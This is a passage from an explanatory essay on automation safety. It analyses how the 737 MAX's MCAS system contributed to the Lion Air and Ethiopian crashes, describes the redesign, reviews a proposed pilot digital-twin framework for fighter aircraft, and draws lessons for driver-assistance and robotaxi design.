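2. If the angle was too high, the flaps were up and the autopilot was off, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees, which took nearly ten seconds.
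3. The pilot could stop or reverse the movement with a switch on the control wheel. This switch adjusts the trim, meaning the stabiliser position at which the aircraft holds its path without constant force on the column.
4. If the reading was still high five seconds after the pilot released the switch, MCAS moved the stabiliser again.

The stabiliser could move only 4.2 degrees in the nose-down direction, so two uncorrected activations could reach the limit. Partial corrections only delayed this. If a hypothetical pilot reversed 1.5 of every 2.5 degrees, the stabiliser would be 4 degrees out of position after four activations. A pilot who never touched the trim switch would have faced only one activation, because MCAS reset only when the pilot used the switch.

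### Three flights with the same fault

On 28 October 2018, mechanics in Bali fitted a replacement angle-of-attack sensor to a Lion Air 737 MAX. A repair shop had miscalibrated it, so it read 21 degrees too high. On the next flight, the captain's control column began to shake at take-off to warn of a stall, and his speed and height readings differed from the first officer's. Once the flaps were up, MCAS began pushing the nose down.

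A third pilot, who was travelling in the cockpit, pointed out that the aircraft was diving. After 12 activations, the captain disconnected the electric trim with two cutout switches. According to KNKT, the crew took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to identify the problem. They flew on to Jakarta, trimming by hand. The captain reported some of the warnings in the aircraft's log, but not the shaking column or his use of the switches, so the mechanics and the next crew knew little about what had happened.

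The next morning the same aircraft took off as Lion Air Flight 610. NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) reports that the automatic nose-down movement occurred more than 20 times in the last six minutes. The captain kept the aircraft level by trimming the nose back up, then handed over to the first officer without describing the problem. The first officer trimmed too little, and the force needed on the column rose above 100 pounds (45 kilograms), against a regulatory limit of 75 pounds. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

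Nine days later, the FAA ordered airlines to add the symptoms of a faulty angle-of-attack sensor to the flight manual and to tell pilots to use the cutout switches. On 10 March 2019, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 used them after MCAS had activated twice. But the stabiliser was still out of position, so they had to keep pulling on the column. About half a minute before the crash, the flight recorder registered two brief electric trim inputs, so the switches were probably back on. MCAS activated again five seconds later. All 157 people on board died.

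The Ethiopian crash is stronger evidence than the Lion Air crash against blaming the pilots alone. KNKT found weaknesses in the Lion Air crew, including poor communication and a first officer who was slow to find the right checklist, as he had been in training. The Ethiopian crew identified the right switches but still lost control. Three crews met the fault, and the only one that survived had an extra person in the cockpit.

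### What Boeing assumed and what pilots knew

Boeing classified an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as a "major" hazard, the second-lowest of four levels. That classification allowed about one failure per 100,000 flight hours, compared with one per 10 million at the next level up, "hazardous".

KNKT reports 25 stall-warning activations around take-off, mostly due to faulty angle-of-attack data, in 17 years and more than 240 million flight hours on 737s. That is about one per 10 million hours. By this measure, a single sensor's failure rate was a hundred times lower than the limit for a "major" hazard but only borderline for a "hazardous" one. From the MAX's own short record, KNKT estimates one sensor failure per million hours. Even at the lower rate, a fleet of 5,000 aircraft each flying 2,000 hours a year would have about one such fault a year.

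Following FAA guidance, Boeing assumed that the pilots would respond correctly within three seconds, and the "major" classification depended on this assumption. MCAS would have moved the stabiliser only 0.8 degrees in that time. The probability analysis did not include human error, although the crew was the main protection against the failure.

On both Lion Air flights, the captain reacted quickly, pulling back on the column within about three seconds of MCAS first activating. On earlier 737s, pulling back interrupts an electric nose-down trim command. Boeing disabled this feature on the MAX while MCAS was operating, because MCAS had to work when a pilot was pulling back near a stall. The captains' natural response therefore did not stop the nose-down trim.

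Boeing's simulator tests could not show how confusing the failure would be, because its engineers moved the stabiliser as MCAS would but did not simulate a faulty sensor. The test pilots therefore had no shaking column or conflicting speed readings to deal with. KNKT says Boeing simulated only a movement of 0.6 degrees, the limit at high speed, but the NTSB says pilots re-evaluated the hazard in a simulator after Boeing had extended MCAS to low speeds.

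Boeing had also proposed in 2016 to leave MCAS out of the flight crew manual and the training on differences from earlier 737s, and the FAA agreed. Boeing reasoned that MCAS ran automatically in the background, that crews were unlikely to encounter it, and that an existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser would cover a failure. But that procedure describes continuous movement, and an MCAS failure looked different because the system stopped when the pilot trimmed and started again five seconds later.

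So Boeing relied on pilots as the safeguard against a function it had not told them about. Alexander and colleagues had warned that a designer who uses a person as a safety function must show that the person will intervene reliably. AINonline's *Test Assumptions Faulty During 737 Max Design, Says NTSB* (2019) quotes NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt as saying that the crews "did not react in the ways Boeing and the FAA assumed".

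In principle, the pilot could always overrule MCAS with the column, the trim switch or the cutout switches. In practice, the column became too heavy, the trim switch reset MCAS, and the cutout switches helped only if the crew worked out what was wrong while the aircraft was still manageable.

### The redesign

Regulators grounded the MAX in March 2019, and the FAA cleared it to fly again in November 2020 with these changes:

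| | Original MCAS | Redesigned MCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | One | Two, with no activation if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees |
| Repeated activation | Possible each time the pilot used the trim switch | Once for each period of high angle of attack |
| Limit on movement | A set amount each time, wherever the stabiliser already was | Stops while the pilot can still control the aircraft with the column alone |
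| Alert that the sensors disagree | Worked only if the airline had chosen an optional display | Standard |
| Pilots' manuals and training | No mention of MCAS | Eight new or revised procedures and special training |

The sensors differed by about 21 degrees on the Lion Air flight and 59 degrees on the Ethiopian one, so comparing them would have kept MCAS off on both. With only two sensors, the software cannot identify the faulty one, so its safest response is to do nothing. This is acceptable because the MAX rarely needs MCAS. An aircraft whose hard limits depend on the same data needs at least a third sensor, so that the software can reject the one that disagrees with the others.

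Boeing stated that pilots would always be able to override the new limit with the column, which gives them in practice the authority they had previously held only in theory. For the stabiliser system as a whole, the FAA set a stricter requirement that safe flight after any foreseeable failure must not depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure. The new training still matters, but pilots no longer have to work out the fault within seconds.

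### A digital model of the pilot

The MAX's software had no information about how overloaded its pilots were. In *A pilot-wellness-informed ecological framework for human-autonomy teaming in future fighter aviation*, Midwood (2026), who works for Canada's defence research agency, proposes to give future fighter aircraft that information. A "digital twin", a computer model of the individual pilot that sensors keep up to date, would estimate things such as fatigue, workload and tolerance of acceleration, and forecast how they will change.

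The proposal divides the work among five parts:

| Part | What it keeps track of | What it does | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Goals, intentions and own condition | Interprets the situation and accepts, rejects or changes options | Commands the mission, authorises actions, can override and fly directly |
| Digital twin | The pilot's physical and mental state | Estimates and forecasts that state, with its uncertainty, and sends alerts | None by default |
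| Intelligent flight-management system | Mission, team, tasks and aircraft | Predicts consequences and proposes options with explanations | Commands only within limits approved in advance |
| Aircraft | Its own sensors, controls, cockpit and life support | Measures, warns and moves the controls | Carries out valid commands and certified safety protections |
| External agents, such as uncrewed aircraft | The shared mission and surroundings | Propose and carry out assigned tasks | Set by mission rules and rules of engagement |

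The response would depend on how strong the twin's evidence of overload is. If it is weak, the flight system might only keep monitoring or ask the pilot to confirm. If it is moderate, the system might simplify the display or postpone a minor task. If the evidence is strong and the danger severe, the system could recommend taking over a task or start a safety mode that the pilot's service had authorised beforehand, for instance if the pilot loses consciousness.

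Nobody has tested this design in flight. Midwood validates no particular aircraft, sensors or software, and calls the framework a research agenda. One prediction is that support which increases in reversible steps will work better than an abrupt transfer of control, except in emergencies that leave no time for gradual steps. Another is that pilots will accept monitoring more readily if there are clear rules on who sees the data. Access to the data is a serious concern because some military pilots already avoid doctors for fear of losing permission to fly.

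Separating the estimate from the command is sensible, since an error in reading a pilot's heart rate should not move the controls. But a model without command authority can still have a lot of influence. If the twin wrongly estimates that the pilot is overloaded, the flight system may hide information the pilot needs, and the pilot may not know it is missing. The remote agent in Austin also had no command authority over the Waymo car, yet the agent's answer led it to pass the school bus.

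Some protections work without monitoring the pilot's condition. The US Air Force's F-16s have a system that uses only the aircraft's movement and a map of the terrain to predict when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, then pulls up automatically. The system has saved pilots who had passed out.

### What carries over to cars

Airline pilots train for emergencies in simulators, work in pairs and have to qualify for each type of aircraft, while most drivers have only a manual. If professionals could not diagnose a function missing from their training, designers should expect even less of car owners. Ford's manual also left out the cruise control's 65 mph cut-off for stopped vehicles.

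Pilots also usually have more time than drivers. The first Lion Air crew survived although they took almost four minutes to work out what to do, whereas the Tempe operator's car hit the pedestrian 5.6 seconds after first detecting her. The assumption that a person will respond within three seconds proved wrong in the cockpit and is no safer on a motorway, where a car at 108 km/h travels 90 metres in that time. However, a car can often stop and wait for help, which an airliner cannot do in flight.

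Hard limits are riskier in cars than in aircraft because other traffic is much closer. Controllers normally keep airliners cruising at the same height about 9 kilometres apart, so a limit that prevents a steep turn is unlikely to cause a collision. A car driving two seconds behind another at 108 km/h is only 60 metres from it, and there may be a cyclist alongside. An aircraft's main limits also concern its own wings and structure, which engineers can measure in advance, while a car's limits often depend on recognising other people and predicting what they will do.

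Drivers have for decades accepted hard limits in cars where the limit is a physical one. Anti-lock brakes release and reapply the brakes to keep the wheels from locking, however hard the driver presses. A frightened driver can therefore stamp on the pedal, as an Airbus pilot can pull the stick fully back. A hard limit is less suitable for keeping a car in its lane, because leaving the lane is sometimes the right thing to do.

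The MAX's remedy for disagreeing sensors only partly applies to cars. Lane-keeping assistance can switch itself off and warn a driver who is already steering. If a robotaxi gets conflicting readings at speed, nobody on board can take over, so it needs enough independent sensors and backup controls to keep driving until it can stop safely.
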